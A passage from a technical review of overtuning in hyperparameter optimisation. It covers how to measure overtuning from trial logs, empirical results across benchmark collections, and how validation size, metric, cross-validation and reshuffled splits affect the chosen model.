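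Agbaria notes the conflict with Schneider and colleagues and attributes it to differences between the experiments. One difference is that Agbaria measured overtuning in points of accuracy, not as a share of the improvement. The effects were also small. Across both search methods, overtuning averaged about 0.04 points on the review task, which had 8,980 validation examples, and 0.28 points on the question task, which had 1,257. Agbaria adds that the data didn't meet the assumptions of the significance test, so the difference between the methods is suggestive at best.

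### Studies that found little adaptive overfitting

A 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas, summarised by Schneider and colleagues, ran the automated tool Auto-sklearn on 17 datasets. It often found a gap on datasets of about 1,000 examples or fewer, but the size of the gap did not correlate significantly with the number of trials. Schröder and colleagues point out two weaknesses. The study used a single run per dataset, whereas they averaged 100 runs to detect a drift of less than a point. It also scored an ensemble, a combination of several good configurations, which tends to reduce the gap caused by any one lucky member.

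Witting, Yan and Viering (2026), in *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations*, compared several kinds of surrogate on published results from the TabArena benchmark. They used half of the data folds for validation and half for testing. Over 200 trials, the distance to the best available score shrank on both halves together, with only small gaps between them late in the search. They report little adaptive overfitting and saw no case where early stopping was needed.

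The design left little room for it, however. Every search had to choose from a fixed list of configurations that had already been trained, mostly at random settings. In one of the two benchmarks, the list held 201 configurations of a single algorithm, XGBoost, so after 200 trials every method had tried practically the whole list and the order hardly mattered. The other benchmark had 3,623 configurations from 23 algorithms. With only about 200 random settings per algorithm, a search that found a lucky configuration had few similar ones to try next. Schröder and colleagues let SMAC3 propose any configuration in the space, so it could keep trying settings close to one that had scored well by luck. Their result is the better guide to how ordinary tuning software behaves, while the result of Witting and colleagues suggests that a short, fixed list of candidates limits overfitting.

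### How bad it could get

The theory of adaptive data analysis, which Dwork and colleagues founded in 2015, deals with what happens when someone reuses the same data to answer questions that depend on earlier answers. Schröder (2024), in a master's thesis also called *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, sets out its two central results. If an experimenter designs T models before seeing any score and then tests them all on n examples, the largest error among the scores is of order

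√(ln T / n)

If each model may depend on all earlier scores, the error can reach the order of

√(T / n)

For 250 trials and 500 examples, the formulas give 0.11 and 0.71, ignoring constants. At 0.71, the validation score could become almost useless.

A simple example shows how using past scores can overfit a validation set more than picking the best of many random tries. If the labels are coin tosses, no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. Someone submits 250 sets of random guesses for 500 validation examples, looks up the accuracy of each set, and reverses all the guesses in any set that scores below 50%. The sets then average about 51.8% on those examples. Combining them by majority vote adds up their small advantages, so the combined classifier scores about 71% on the validation set, although its true accuracy is still 50%. Picking the single best set of guesses would have given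 only about 56%.

Hyperparameter tuning can't do this, because a search can only choose hyperparameters, not write the predictions itself. Suppose there are four hyperparameters, each with 20 values that lead to noticeably different models. That makes 160,000 possible configurations, all fixed before the search begins. Even a search that found the luckiest one would gain, on average, no more than the expected maximum of 160,000 draws, about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.8 for 250 random trials. In the running example, where luck has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across configurations, that limits inflation to about 3.6 points, compared with 2.25 for random search. A real search would stay below that limit, because 250 trials explore only part of the space and neighbouring configurations share much of their luck.

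The ceiling rises slowly with the size of the search space. Schröder and colleagues' space for classification had 9,792 combinations of algorithm and preparation steps before counting numerical settings, which gave SMAC3 more chances to find a configuration that scored well by luck than a search over four numbers would have. Experimenters also use past scores less efficiently than the worst case requires, and they aren't trying to overfit the validation set. Schröder and colleagues cite a study of Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, that found few signs of adaptive overfitting even though competitors had repeatedly submitted models and seen their scores.

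More classes should also reduce overfitting. Schröder's thesis cites Feldman and colleagues (2019), who showed that the theoretical worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of classes. In the coin-toss trick, a random guess among ten classes is right only one time in ten, so each score reveals less about any particular label and the vote has less information to combine.

The evidence from tuning is weaker. The 2025 paper found significantly less drift on datasets with more than two classes (p = 0.03) and called for further research. The thesis, a year earlier, also reported that 41 of 48 classification datasets were affected, but it found that the number of classes made no difference. Having ten classes may therefore not protect against drift.

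Dwork and colleagues also proposed a defence called thresholdout. It compares a model's training score with its validation score. If the two are close, it reports only the training score, and otherwise it reports the validation score with random noise added. The search then learns less about the quirks of the validation set. Schröder built this into Bayesian optimisation and cut overfitting to the validation data by 12% on average over the classification datasets, but the selected configurations performed 0.3% worse on new data.

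## Measuring overtuning and how common it is

A smaller gap can come with a worse model, as it did with thresholdout, so a team checking whether its search did harm has to measure the gap and the chosen model's quality separately. It can do this after the search, using the log of trials and a test set not used in tuning.

### What to record

For every trial, the log should record the validation error and the test error of the same trained model. This usually adds little computation, because the model only has to make predictions on more examples. The search software must never receive the test errors. Trials that never had the lowest validation error so far also need a test error, because one of the measures below depends on them.

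Many pipelines retrain the winning configuration on the training and validation data together before testing it, which makes sense for the final model but hides part of the gap.

The test set can measure overtuning only if nobody uses it to choose a configuration. If someone deploys the configuration with the lowest test error, they have again picked the best of many noisy scores. The test set has then become a second validation set, and an unbiased estimate of that configuration's error requires new data.

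### Four measures on one log

Write λ*ₜ for the incumbent after t trials, and val and test for a configuration's validation and test error. Schneider and colleagues define the four measures as follows:

validation–test gap = test(λ*ₜ) − val(λ*ₜ)

overtuning = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λ*ₛ), over all incumbents up to trial t

relative overtuning = overtuning / (test(λ*₁) − min test(λ*ₛ)), over the same incumbents

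test regret = test(λ*ₜ) − min test(λᵢ), over all configurations tried up to trial t

The first incumbent, λ*₁, is simply the first configuration tried. For accuracy, where higher is better, the signs reverse.

The next table applies these formulas after each trial of an invented search. Gap, overtuning and regret are in percentage points.

| Trial | Validation error | Test error | Incumbent | Gap | Overtuning | Relative overtuning | Test regret |
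|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 25.0% | Trial 1 | 1.0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 2 | 27.0% | 26.0% | Trial 1 | 1.0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 21.0% | Trial 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20.5% | 20.0% | Trial 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 19.0% | 22.0% | Trial 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 20.5% | Trial 5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The search returns trial 5, which has a reported error of 19% and a test error of 22%, so the gap is three points. The overtuning is one point, because stopping after trial 3 or 4 would have given a test error of 21%. Tuning had lowered the test error by four points, from 25% to 21%, before raising it by one, so the relative overtuning is 1/4, or 0.25.

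Trial 4 has the lowest test error of all, but it never had the best validation score, so the search would not have returned it at any stopping point. It therefore counts towards test regret and not towards overtuning. (Schneider and colleagues also define an oracle regret, measured against the best configuration in the whole search space, which is rarely possible to compute.)

A relative overtuning above 1 means the search ended with a worse model than it started with. If trial 5 had a test error of 26%, the overtuning would be five points and the relative overtuning 5/4, or 1.25.

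Further trials can also remove overtuning, so the amount measured depends on when the team measures it. Suppose a seventh trial had a validation error of 18.5% and a test error of 20.6%. It would become the incumbent, and since no earlier incumbent had a lower test error, overtuning would return to zero.

Only the final test error can show which of two searches is better. Schneider and colleagues compare a search that tries one configuration and gets a test error of 35% with one that tries ten, reaches 20%, and ends at 22%. Only the second search overtunes, but its final test error is 13 points lower.

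### When a gap turns into overtuning

Let s be the trial whose incumbent had the lowest test error, and t the current trial. Writing each test error as the validation error plus the gap gives

overtuning = (gapₜ − gapₛ) − (val(λ*ₛ) − val(λ*ₜ))

The second bracket is how much the validation error has improved since trial s. It can't be negative, because a configuration becomes the incumbent only if it scores at least as well on the validation set as the previous incumbent. Overtuning therefore occurs only if the gap has grown by more than the validation error has fallen. In the invented log, the gap grew by two points between trials 3 and 5 while validation error fell by one, so there is one point of overtuning.

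Overtuning requires at least one of the two incumbents to have a gap between validation and test error, since otherwise the first bracket would be zero. But even a growing gap doesn't guarantee overtuning. In a counterexample from Schneider and colleagues, two successive incumbents have validation errors of 30% and 20% and test errors of 40% and 35%. The gap grows from 10 to 15 points, but validation error falls by 10 points, so the second configuration still has the lower test error.

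### Luck in the test set

The test set is also finite, so its error estimates are noisy. The formulas for overtuning and regret both subtract the lowest of several such estimates, which biases both measures upwards for the same reason that the best validation score is too good.

Suppose two incumbents are equally good but disagree on 6% of examples, as in the earlier running example. The difference between their test errors has a standard deviation of √(d/n), where d is the share of examples they disagree on and n is the number of test examples. That is 1.1 points with 500 test examples and 0.35 points with 5,000. The true overtuning is zero, but the measured overtuning would average 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.44 and 0.14 points. If the test set in the invented log had 500 examples, one point of measured overtuning would be weak evidence that the search did harm.

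Overtuning can't be negative, so its average over repeated searches is almost certain to be above zero. The averages were above zero in all 16 of Agbaria's combinations of task, language model and search method, but their sizes, a fraction of a point, are more informative.

Test regret is the difference in test accuracy between the configuration that is best on the test set and the one that is best on the validation set. Fregonara and colleagues measured it for 40 pairs of neural network and dataset, running 30 random trials for each pair and repeating everything 30 times. It averaged 0.08 to 0.18 points for the eight networks on CIFAR-10, and 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small text task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In 35 of the 40 pairs, the regret was smaller than the standard deviation of test accuracy from run to run.

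Fregonara and colleagues then tested the chosen CIFAR-10 configurations on 2,000 separately collected images. The difference between the two choices was within run-to-run noise, which suggests that much of the small regret was due to luck on the original test images.

### An early demonstration

Cawley and Talbot avoided test-set noise by using a synthetic problem on which they could compute a classifier's true error. The data were points on a plane from four overlapping round clouds, two for each class, and the best possible classifier would get about 12.4% of points wrong. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each dataset. The classifier labelled new points by their similarity to the training points. Its hyperparameters were a penalty strength and a scale for each coordinate that set how fast similarity fell with distance along it.

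A numerical optimiser adjusted these hyperparameters step by step to lower the four-fold cross-validation error. Averaged over the 1,000 datasets, that error fell throughout, while the true error fell for about 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The rise was much larger on one dataset that Cawley and Talbot plotted separately. It was not due to the type of classifier, which got only 12.5% wrong with 4,096 training points and hyperparameters tuned on the true error.

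The turning point doesn't carry over to other searches. This experiment used a very small dataset of 64 points, and each step changed the hyperparameters only a little, whereas a trial of Bayesian optimisation can jump anywhere in the search space.

Cawley and Talbot also looked for the effect in 13 benchmark datasets, mostly real ones with 140 to 1,300 training examples. They compared the classifier with one scale per input feature to a simpler version with a single scale for all features. The simpler version is a special case of the flexible one, so with perfect tuning the flexible version could never be worse. But on eight of the 13 datasets, the flexible version had a lower cross-validation error and a higher test error. The worst case was a heart-disease dataset with 170 training examples and 13 features, where the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%.

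This second experiment shows that adding hyperparameters can make the tuned model worse when there is little data to tune them on. It doesn't measure overtuning as defined above, because it compares the results of two searches rather than two incumbents of one search.

### How often it happens

The largest count of overtuning comes from Schneider and colleagues, who reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, all with both validation and test scores. The runs they counted were random searches or fixed grids, which can stand in for random search, so the figures describe random search, not Bayesian optimisation.

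| Collection | Models and datasets | Trials per run | Overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet | Neural networks on 4 regression datasets | 62,208 | Almost none |
| LCBench | Neural networks on 35 classification datasets | 2,000 | Minimal |
| PD1 | Deep neural networks on 18 tasks | 1,300 or more | Minimal |
| WDTB | 8 algorithms on 45 tabular datasets | About 400 | Mostly in classification |
| TabZilla | 20 algorithms on 176 classification datasets | About 29 | More for neural networks than for boosted trees |
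| TabRepo | 9 algorithms on 175 tabular datasets | 30 to 200 | In over half of runs |
| Nagler and colleagues | 4 algorithms on 10 classification datasets | 500 | In over half of runs |

Across all the collections, about 60% of runs had no overtuning and about 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, meaning the search returned a configuration with a worse test score than the first one it tried. In TabRepo and the data from Nagler and colleagues, more than 15% of runs were above 1.

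These percentages leave out 38.5% of all runs. Schneider and colleagues dropped every run in which tuning had improved the test score by less than 0.001 (0.1 points of accuracy), because relative overtuning divides by that improvement and becomes meaningless when it is close to zero. The 10% of remaining runs that ended below their starting point make up about 6% of all runs. Some of the excluded runs must also have ended below their starting point, since they had almost nothing to gain from tuning. If all of them did, the share would be about 45%, so the true figure is between about 6% and 45%.

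The collections also have very unequal weight in the pooled figures. Before exclusions, the three collections with hardly any overtuning contributed only 122 runs in total, while the data from Nagler and colleagues contributed 14,400. The 10% figure is therefore a fair estimate for small and medium-sized tabular datasets, but probably too high for deep networks with large validation sets.

A newer benchmark, *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), has no such exclusion. It tuned 21 models on up to 94 biomedical datasets, trying up to 100 configurations of each model as well as its default settings. The default could itself be selected, so when a tuned model did worse than the default on the test set, the validation score had led to the selection of a worse configuration. This happened in 452 of 1,889 cases (24%), adding up the paper's counts for the three types of metric.

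A default chosen by experts is harder to beat than the random first configuration in Schneider and colleagues' runs, which would explain part of the higher rate. Some of the 452 losses must also be test-set noise, since any difference above a rounding error counted as a loss. But many were large enough to matter. Among the 311 losses measured in ROC AUC, the median was 1.1 points and the largest was 24.4.

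Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues also compared the configuration chosen from the first 25 with the one chosen from the first 100. In 497 of 1,882 cases (26%), the choice from 100 had a better validation score but a worse test score. With 200 configurations instead of 100, this happened in 539 of 1,881 cases (29%). The researchers call these rates descriptive proxies for overtuning because the counts depend on using 25 configurations as the reference point.

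### When a small loss looks severe

Relative overtuning can make a trivial loss look serious. Suppose tuning lowers the test error from 20.0% to 19.8%, but the search ends at 20.1%. Dividing the overtuning of 0.3 points by the possible improvement of 0.2 points gives a relative overtuning of 1.5. The run in the invented log above lost a full point, yet its relative overtuning was only 0.25.

Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that small improvements may come from algorithms that gain little from tuning, or from search spaces so narrow that every configuration performs about the same. Their threshold of 0.001 removes only the most extreme ratios. A team checking its own search should therefore first compare the overtuning in points with the noise in the test set, and then look at the ratio.

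### Data size and model family

The statistical models that Schneider and colleagues used to compare search methods on Nagler and colleagues' data also estimate the effects of dataset size and algorithm. The next table gives these effects for the same 250-trial searches scored by ROC AUC, again converted from the coefficients. The baselines are elastic net, a linear model with two kinds of penalty, and a dataset of 500 examples for training and validation together.

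| Change from the baseline | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurs | Gap, in points | Test regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 7.0 times | 8.6 times | 3.8 larger | 1.0 higher |
| XGBoost | 5.0 times | 4.7 times | 1.9 larger | 0.5 higher |
| Neural network | 4.3 times | 2.9 times | 2.8 larger | 1.7 higher |
| 1,000 examples | 0.75 times | 0.82 times | 2.1 smaller | 0.7 lower |
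| 5,000 examples | 0.37 times | 0.60 times | 4.5 smaller | 1.6 lower |

More data helped on every measure. Ten times as many examples cut the odds of overtuning by more than half and removed 4.5 points of the gap. Schneider and colleagues found that the splitting scheme and the metric also matter. Their statistical models have no interaction terms, so the estimated benefit of extra data is the same factor for a linear model and a neural network.

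CatBoost and XGBoost both build many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. CatBoost has the worst results in the two overtuning columns, but the neural network has the highest test regret, meaning it lost the most points by not choosing its best configuration. One likely reason for the difference is the ratio just described. If CatBoost does well with its first configuration, tuning can add little, so even a small loss is a large share of the gain.

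Flexible models overtuned more than linear ones in this dataset, but results for boosted trees vary between collections. In WDTB and TabZilla, boosted trees were among the most robust algorithms and neural networks overtuned more. In TabRepo, CatBoost was again among the algorithms most prone to overtuning, together with two neural networks. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found large differences between boosted-tree packages. Going from 25 to 100 configurations improved the validation score but worsened the test score in 40% of datasets for LightGBM and 26% for CatBoost. The rate was 37% for a plain neural network and 18% for ridge regression, a linear model.

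Neural networks overtuned more than most other models on tabular data, but there was almost no overtuning on FCNet, LCBench and PD1, which contain only neural networks. The amount and type of data probably matter more here than the model family.

How much a model gains from tuning also matters. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found that a tuned support vector machine, a classifier that depends heavily on its settings, beat the default version on 87 of 93 datasets. TabPFNv2.5, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables, works well without tuning. Its tuned version beat the default on 34 of 80 datasets and lost on 37.

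### The number of trials

In the 14,400 random searches, the odds of overtuning rose quickly at first and then levelled off. According to the curve Schneider and colleagues fitted, the odds were 1.7 times as high after 250 trials as after 50, but about the same after 500 as after 250. Where overtuning occurred, its relative size grew by only about 16% between 50 and 500 trials.

One reason is that random search changes its incumbent less often as it runs. If the configurations come from the same distribution, the chance that trial t sets a new best validation score is 1/t. On average, a search finds about six incumbents in its first 250 trials and only 0.7 more in the next 250, so doubling the budget gives it few chances to switch to a worse or better model.

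Trying twenty times as many hyperparameter configurations can give no better result on test data. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, trained thousands of random configurations of LightGBM and a neural network on the 51 datasets of TabArena. They drew random sets of different sizes, chose the configuration with the best validation score in each, and measured how often it beat the choice from a random set of 200 on the test data. The average win rate, where 0.5 means no advantage, peaked at 0.50 to 0.53, depending on the model, with sets of 500 to 750 configurations. With 4,000 configurations it fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, which Chistyakov and colleagues attribute to overfitting the validation split.

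## Choosing the validation data, the metric and the splits

Extra trials help little once noise in the validation scores determines which configuration ranks first. A team can reduce that noise before the first trial by choosing how many examples to hold out, how many splits to average over, which metric to optimise, and whether to use the same split for every trial.

### How much data to withhold

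Suppose the team in the running example has 2,500 labelled examples besides its test set. It can train on 2,000 and validate on 500, or train on 1,500 and validate on 1,000. The table gives the expected result of 250 random trials, under the earlier assumptions that accuracy averages 85% and that luck has a correlation of 0.75 between configurations. The true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point.

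| | 500 withheld | 1,000 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Standard error of one score | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| Excess of the best score over its true accuracy | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| True accuracy of the chosen configuration, if less training data did no harm | 87.20% | 87.46% |

The larger validation set brings the reported score noticeably closer to the model's true performance, but the chosen configuration is only a quarter of a point better. If training on 1,500 examples instead of 2,000 lowers accuracy by half a point, a team that deploys the winning model without retraining it loses more than it gains.

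Retraining the winner on all 2,500 examples does not fully recover the lost accuracy. The search tuned the hyperparameters for 1,500 examples, and these may not be the best for 2,500, since a model trained on more data usually needs a weaker penalty. Withholding more data for validation increases this mismatch, while each doubling of the validation set removes less noise than the one before.

With very little data, no single split works well. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), a study of lung disease detection, tuned boosted trees over 192 configurations, using folds of about 18 people. The ROC AUC had a standard error of roughly 10 points, far more than the difference between neighbouring configurations. For models with one or two inputs, rerunning the procedure changed the final AUC by up to 8 points.

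Holding out another set to check the result doesn't help, because it leaves less data for everything else. Lévesque's 2018 thesis found that choosing the final configuration on a separate set made the chosen models worse. The alternative is cross-validation.

### One split or several

Nagler, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization*, ran their searches with four splitting schemes. In each scheme, a model trained on 80% of the data and made predictions on the other 20%. Schneider and colleagues later estimated how the scheme affects overtuning, using the same statistical models they used for dataset size and algorithm. The next table converts their coefficients for the 250-trial searches scored by ROC AUC. These searches include both random search and Bayesian optimisation, and the baseline is a single holdout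 split.

| Scheme | Model fits per trial | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning where it occurs | Gap, in points | Test regret, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five random holdout splits | 5 | 0.74 times | 0.72 times | 2.9 smaller | 0.6 lower |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 5 | 0.69 times | 0.70 times | 3.1 smaller | 0.7 lower |
| 5-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 0.63 times | 0.61 times | 4.4 smaller | 0.9 lower |

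The estimated gap with one holdout split was 5.9 points for an elastic net with 500 examples. Using five fits instead of one removes about half of that gap, and using 25 instead of five removes another 1.3 points. The effects on overtuning were nearly the same in the larger set of random searches, which used 500 trials and three metrics.

Repeated cross-validation shrinks the gap about as much as having ten times as many examples. Ten times the data cut the odds of overtuning to 0.37 times the baseline, and repeated cross-validation reduces them less. Repeating it with new partitions averages out the variation from how the examples are split, but not the variation from which examples were drawn.

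The comparison gives both methods the same number of trials, but 250 trials with 5-fold cross-validation take as much compute as 1,250 with holdout. With equal compute and the running example's 2,500 examples, the earlier formulas predict that the chosen configuration's true accuracy will be about 87.6% for holdout and 87.5% to 87.7% for cross-validation, depending on how much the overlap between training sets matters. With only 500 examples, they predict 86.6% for holdout and 86.8% to 87.2% for cross-validation. So cross-validation chooses better models mainly when data are scarce. Cross-validation's best score is less inflated in both cases, but an honest estimate still requires untouched data or nested cross-validation.

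Deep-learning teams seldom use cross-validation because each fit takes so much compute. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tested whether it would help on small datasets. The experiments tuned pretrained image networks with TPE for 50 trials on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions, using 100 to 3,000 images for training and validation combined. The main measure was the absolute difference between the best validation ROC AUC and the test AUC of the final model, which was retrained on all the training and validation images.

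Cross-validation with five folds reduced this difference in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and size. For one network on X-rays, the reduction was 11.6 points with 100 images and 1.2 points with 3,000. The final models improved much less. On X-rays, the same network's test AUC was 5.1 points higher with 100 images, 1.2 points higher with 300, and at most half a point higher with more images. On skin lesions, the advantage never exceeded 0.9 points. On a third dataset, with 200 classes and 2,000 to 10,000 images, the scores were accurate under every scheme.

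Fewer than five folds may be enough. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Wainer and Cawley of 15 ways to tune support vector machines, in which two or three folds often gave models as good as five folds, with less computation.

Related examples have to stay on the same side of a split, whatever the scheme. The skin-lesion data contain several photographs of some lesions, and Buturović kept all photographs of one lesion together. If they were separated, a network could score well by recognising a lesion it had seen in training, and the search would favour configurations that memorise. Buturović also kept the class proportions equal across splits, which matters when one class is rare.

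### Which metric to optimise

Accuracy depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of a threshold. If a model's probability for the correct class drops from 0.51 to 0.49, the prediction becomes a full mistake, but if it drops from 0.99 to 0.51, accuracy doesn't change. Many small, meaningless shifts in the model therefore make the score jump, while large shifts in confidence can leave it unchanged.

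Log loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the correct class. If q drops from 0.51 to 0.49 on one example, the loss on that example rises by only 0.04, whereas a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 raises it by 0.66. Every example contributes some information about the model's quality, so log loss usually separates two similar configurations more reliably than accuracy does.

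ROC AUC uses more information than accuracy because it takes the ranking of the examples into account, but it depends heavily on the rarer class. Each positive example contributes an equal share of the total. In Buturović's smallest X-ray experiments, the holdout set had 20 images, about five of them showing pneumonia. Moving one of those five from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.2.

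The published tuning runs are mostly consistent with this reasoning. In LCBench and PD1, the collections with deep networks, Schneider and colleagues found that classification error was more prone to overtuning than log loss. In TabZilla and TabRepo, two-class problems scored by ROC AUC showed more overtuning than problems with more classes scored by log loss, but either the metric or the number of classes could explain that difference.

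The statistical models of the 500-trial random searches gave less clear-cut results. Log loss had 25% higher odds of some overtuning than accuracy, but when overtuning occurred, its relative size was less than half as large. ROC AUC had about twice the odds of accuracy, with a relative size about 20% smaller. ROC AUC's gap was also 2.1 points larger than accuracy's, and its test regret was 1.2 points larger.

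Log loss probably has higher odds partly because accuracy produces ties. With 100 validation examples, accuracy moves in steps of one percentage point, so a new configuration becomes the incumbent only if it gets at least one more example right. Log loss almost never ties, so the incumbent changes more often, and each change may be to a slightly worse model. These extra cases are mostly small.

These results concern searches that used the same metric for tuning and testing, so they don't show that a team that cares about accuracy should tune on log loss. Accuracy and log loss can favour different models because log loss penalises confident mistakes severely. A single example whose correct class got a probability of 0.001 adds about as much loss as ten examples at 0.5, so a network that becomes more accurate but also overconfident can have a worse log loss. Log loss is the natural choice if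 the final use depends on good probabilities. If it depends on ranking or on decisions, tuning on the target metric with more folds is safer, and log loss can help to break ties between configurations.

### A fresh split for every trial

Most people who run a search score every configuration on the same split, reasoning that this makes the comparison fairer. Nagler and colleagues checked 12 tuning tools and found that nine kept the split fixed, while the other three were unclear or inconsistent. In one of Optuna's examples, the function that runs each trial also splits the data, without a random seed, so every trial gets a new split. A team that copies such code is reshuffling, perhaps without knowing it.

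Nagler and colleagues studied what happens when a team does this on purpose. They too split a configuration's measured result into its true value, here the expected loss μ(λ), and its luck ε(λ):

μ̂(λ) = μ(λ) + ε(λ)

For large datasets, they prove that the luck behaves like a Gaussian process, meaning that the luck of any set of configurations follows a joint bell curve. With n examples for training and validation together, its variance and covariance are

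Var ε(λ) = σ² K(λ, λ) / n

Cov(ε(λ), ε(λ′)) = τ² σ² K(λ, λ′) / n

Here K(λ, λ′) is the covariance between the losses of two configurations on one new example. It depends on the models, while the splitting scheme affects only σ² and τ². (These are Nagler and colleagues' symbols. Earlier, σ was the standard error of a score and τ the spread of true accuracies.) σ² is the factor by which leaving examples out of validation increases the variance of a score. τ² is the fraction of the noise shared between configurations that remains after reshuffling, and it equals 1 when reshuffling removes none of it.

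In the table below, α is the fraction of data withheld and M is the number of splits per trial. The last two columns use α = 0.2 and M = 5.

| Scheme | σ² | τ² | σ², 80/20 splits | τ², 80/20 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | 1/α | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Reshuffled holdout | 1/α | α | 5 | 0.2 |
| M random holdout splits | 1 + (1 − α)/(Mα) | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| The same, reshuffled | 1 + (1 − α)/(Mα) | 1/σ² | 1.8 | 0.56 |
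| M-fold cross-validation, fixed or reshuffled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Holdout has five times the variance of cross-validation because it validates on only a fifth of the data. Reshuffling the split for each configuration doesn't change that variance, but it makes the errors in two configurations' scores much less correlated, because the configurations share only a fifth of their validation examples on average. Cross-validation validates on every example once, whatever the partition, so reshuffling the folds makes no difference in large samples.

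When configurations share less luck, the best score is more inflated. In the running example, the correlation between two configurations' luck would fall from 0.75 to 0.15. If all 250 configurations were equally good, the expected inflation would rise from 2.25 points to about 4.2.

Reshuffling can still lead to a better model, because the error in the validation loss on a fixed split varies smoothly across the search space. Suppose the true loss has a wide, flat valley in which many configurations are nearly as good as the best. If the fixed split makes that whole valley look worse than a mediocre region, the search picks a mediocre configuration, and more trials don't help. With a fresh split for each trial, the errors are mostly independent, so at least one of the many good configurations in the valley will probably get a low validation loss and be selected.

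Reshuffling the split for each configuration can be harmful in two cases. If the random errors in the validation scores are strongly correlated across all configurations, a fixed split shifts the scores up or down together and preserves their ranking, which reshuffling would disrupt. If only a narrow region of the search space contains good configurations, reshuffling gives the many bad ones more chances to be selected by luck.

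Nagler and colleagues turn this into a bound on the expected regret, the true loss of the chosen configuration λ̂ minus that of the best candidate λ*:

E[μ(λ̂) − μ(λ*)] ≤ σ_max √d [8 + B(τ) − A(τ)]

B(τ) = 48 [√(1 − τ²) √(ln J) + τ √(1 + ln₊(3κ))]

A(τ) = √(1 − τ²) (σ_min/σ_max) √(ln₊(σ_max / (2mη²)))

There are J candidates and d hyperparameters, and the standard deviation of the luck lies between σ_min and σ_max. The constant κ is large when luck changes quickly from one configuration to the next. The constant m measures how steeply the true loss rises around its minimum, and η is small when the candidates cover the space densely. ln₊ is the logarithm with negative values replaced by zero.

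B accounts for a poor configuration beating all the good ones by chance, and A for a configuration near the optimum scoring well by chance. Reshuffling lowers τ, which raises A and usually B. If κ is large, B rises little, so reshuffling can help. If the loss is steep compared with the noise, A is zero and reshuffling doesn't improve the bound. The constants come from a worst-case argument, so the bound is useful for the direction of these effects but not their size.

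A simulation with one hyperparameter agreed with the theory. Nagler and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy loss curves for each setting and recorded the true loss at the lowest point of each curve. Reshuffling helped when the true curve was flat and the noise was weakly correlated, but hurt when the curve was steeper or the noise was more strongly correlated.

### Reshuffling in real searches

In their benchmark, Nagler and colleagues gave random search the same 500 configurations under every scheme, so any difference in the results came from the splits. They retrained each configuration on all the training and validation data and tested it on 5,000 other examples. The random searches alone needed 33.6 million model fits.

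On ROC AUC, reshuffled holdout led to substantially better models than fixed holdout. Its final test performance was similar to ordinary 5-fold cross-validation, but it needed only one model fit per trial instead of five. Reshuffling made less difference with five random holdout splits and very little with cross-validation, as the theory predicts. Two reshuffled holdout splits per trial often did about as well as three to five fixed ones.

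Log loss was an exception, because reshuffling rarely helped and usually made the chosen model worse on small datasets. The theory assumes that a model's loss changes little when one training example changes, and Nagler and colleagues note that this assumption typically fails for very sensitive losses. Log loss is very sensitive because a single confident mistake can dominate the average.

Nagler and colleagues also ran the Bayesian optimisers HEBO and SMAC3 for 250 trials, tuning for ROC AUC. Both generally found better models than random search, with either a fixed or a reshuffled holdout. Reshuffling strongly improved all three methods and narrowed the lead of Bayesian optimisation over random search. They suggest that the search method may matter less for the final model than whether the split is fixed or reshuffled.

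Their theory covers only a fixed list of candidates, so it doesn't explain why fresh splits should help a search that learns from its scores. One likely reason is that, with a fresh 80/20 split for each configuration, the scores of neighbouring configurations share only about a fifth of the chance error they would share on a fixed split. The rest behaves like ordinary noise, which the surrogate can smooth away.

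Schneider and colleagues measured the effect on overtuning in the 500-trial random searches. Over all schemes and metrics together, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning, with odds about 4% higher and a relative size about 5% larger. For holdout with ROC AUC, the result reversed:

| Effect of reshuffling, holdout with ROC AUC | |
|---|---|
| Odds of any overtuning | 23% lower |
| Relative overtuning where it occurs | 24% smaller |
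| Test regret | 0.57 points lower |
| Validation–test gap | 5.5 points larger |

Reshuffling the holdout split led to the selection of better models, but their validation scores were much more misleading. A team that reshuffles should therefore never report the best validation score as the model's performance.

Buturović, who also used holdout and ROC AUC, found no consistent benefit from reshuffling on images. The difference between validation and test AUC was larger with reshuffling in 11 of the 12 medical comparisons, but the theory predicts this, and it doesn't mean the chosen models were worse. Their test AUC is a better guide to that, and it was mostly within a point of the test AUC with fixed holdout. With 100 images, test AUC was 5.5 points higher with reshuffling for one network on X-rays, 1.1 points higher for the other, and the same on skin lesions, but with so few runs these results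 could be due to chance. The searches were also much shorter, at 50 trials, so they had fewer chances to select a configuration that did well on a fixed split by luck. The case for reshuffling is therefore strongest for small tabular datasets and long searches.

| Situation | Recommended scheme |
|---|---|
| Up to about 1,000 examples and quick training | 5-fold cross-validation, repeated if compute allows |
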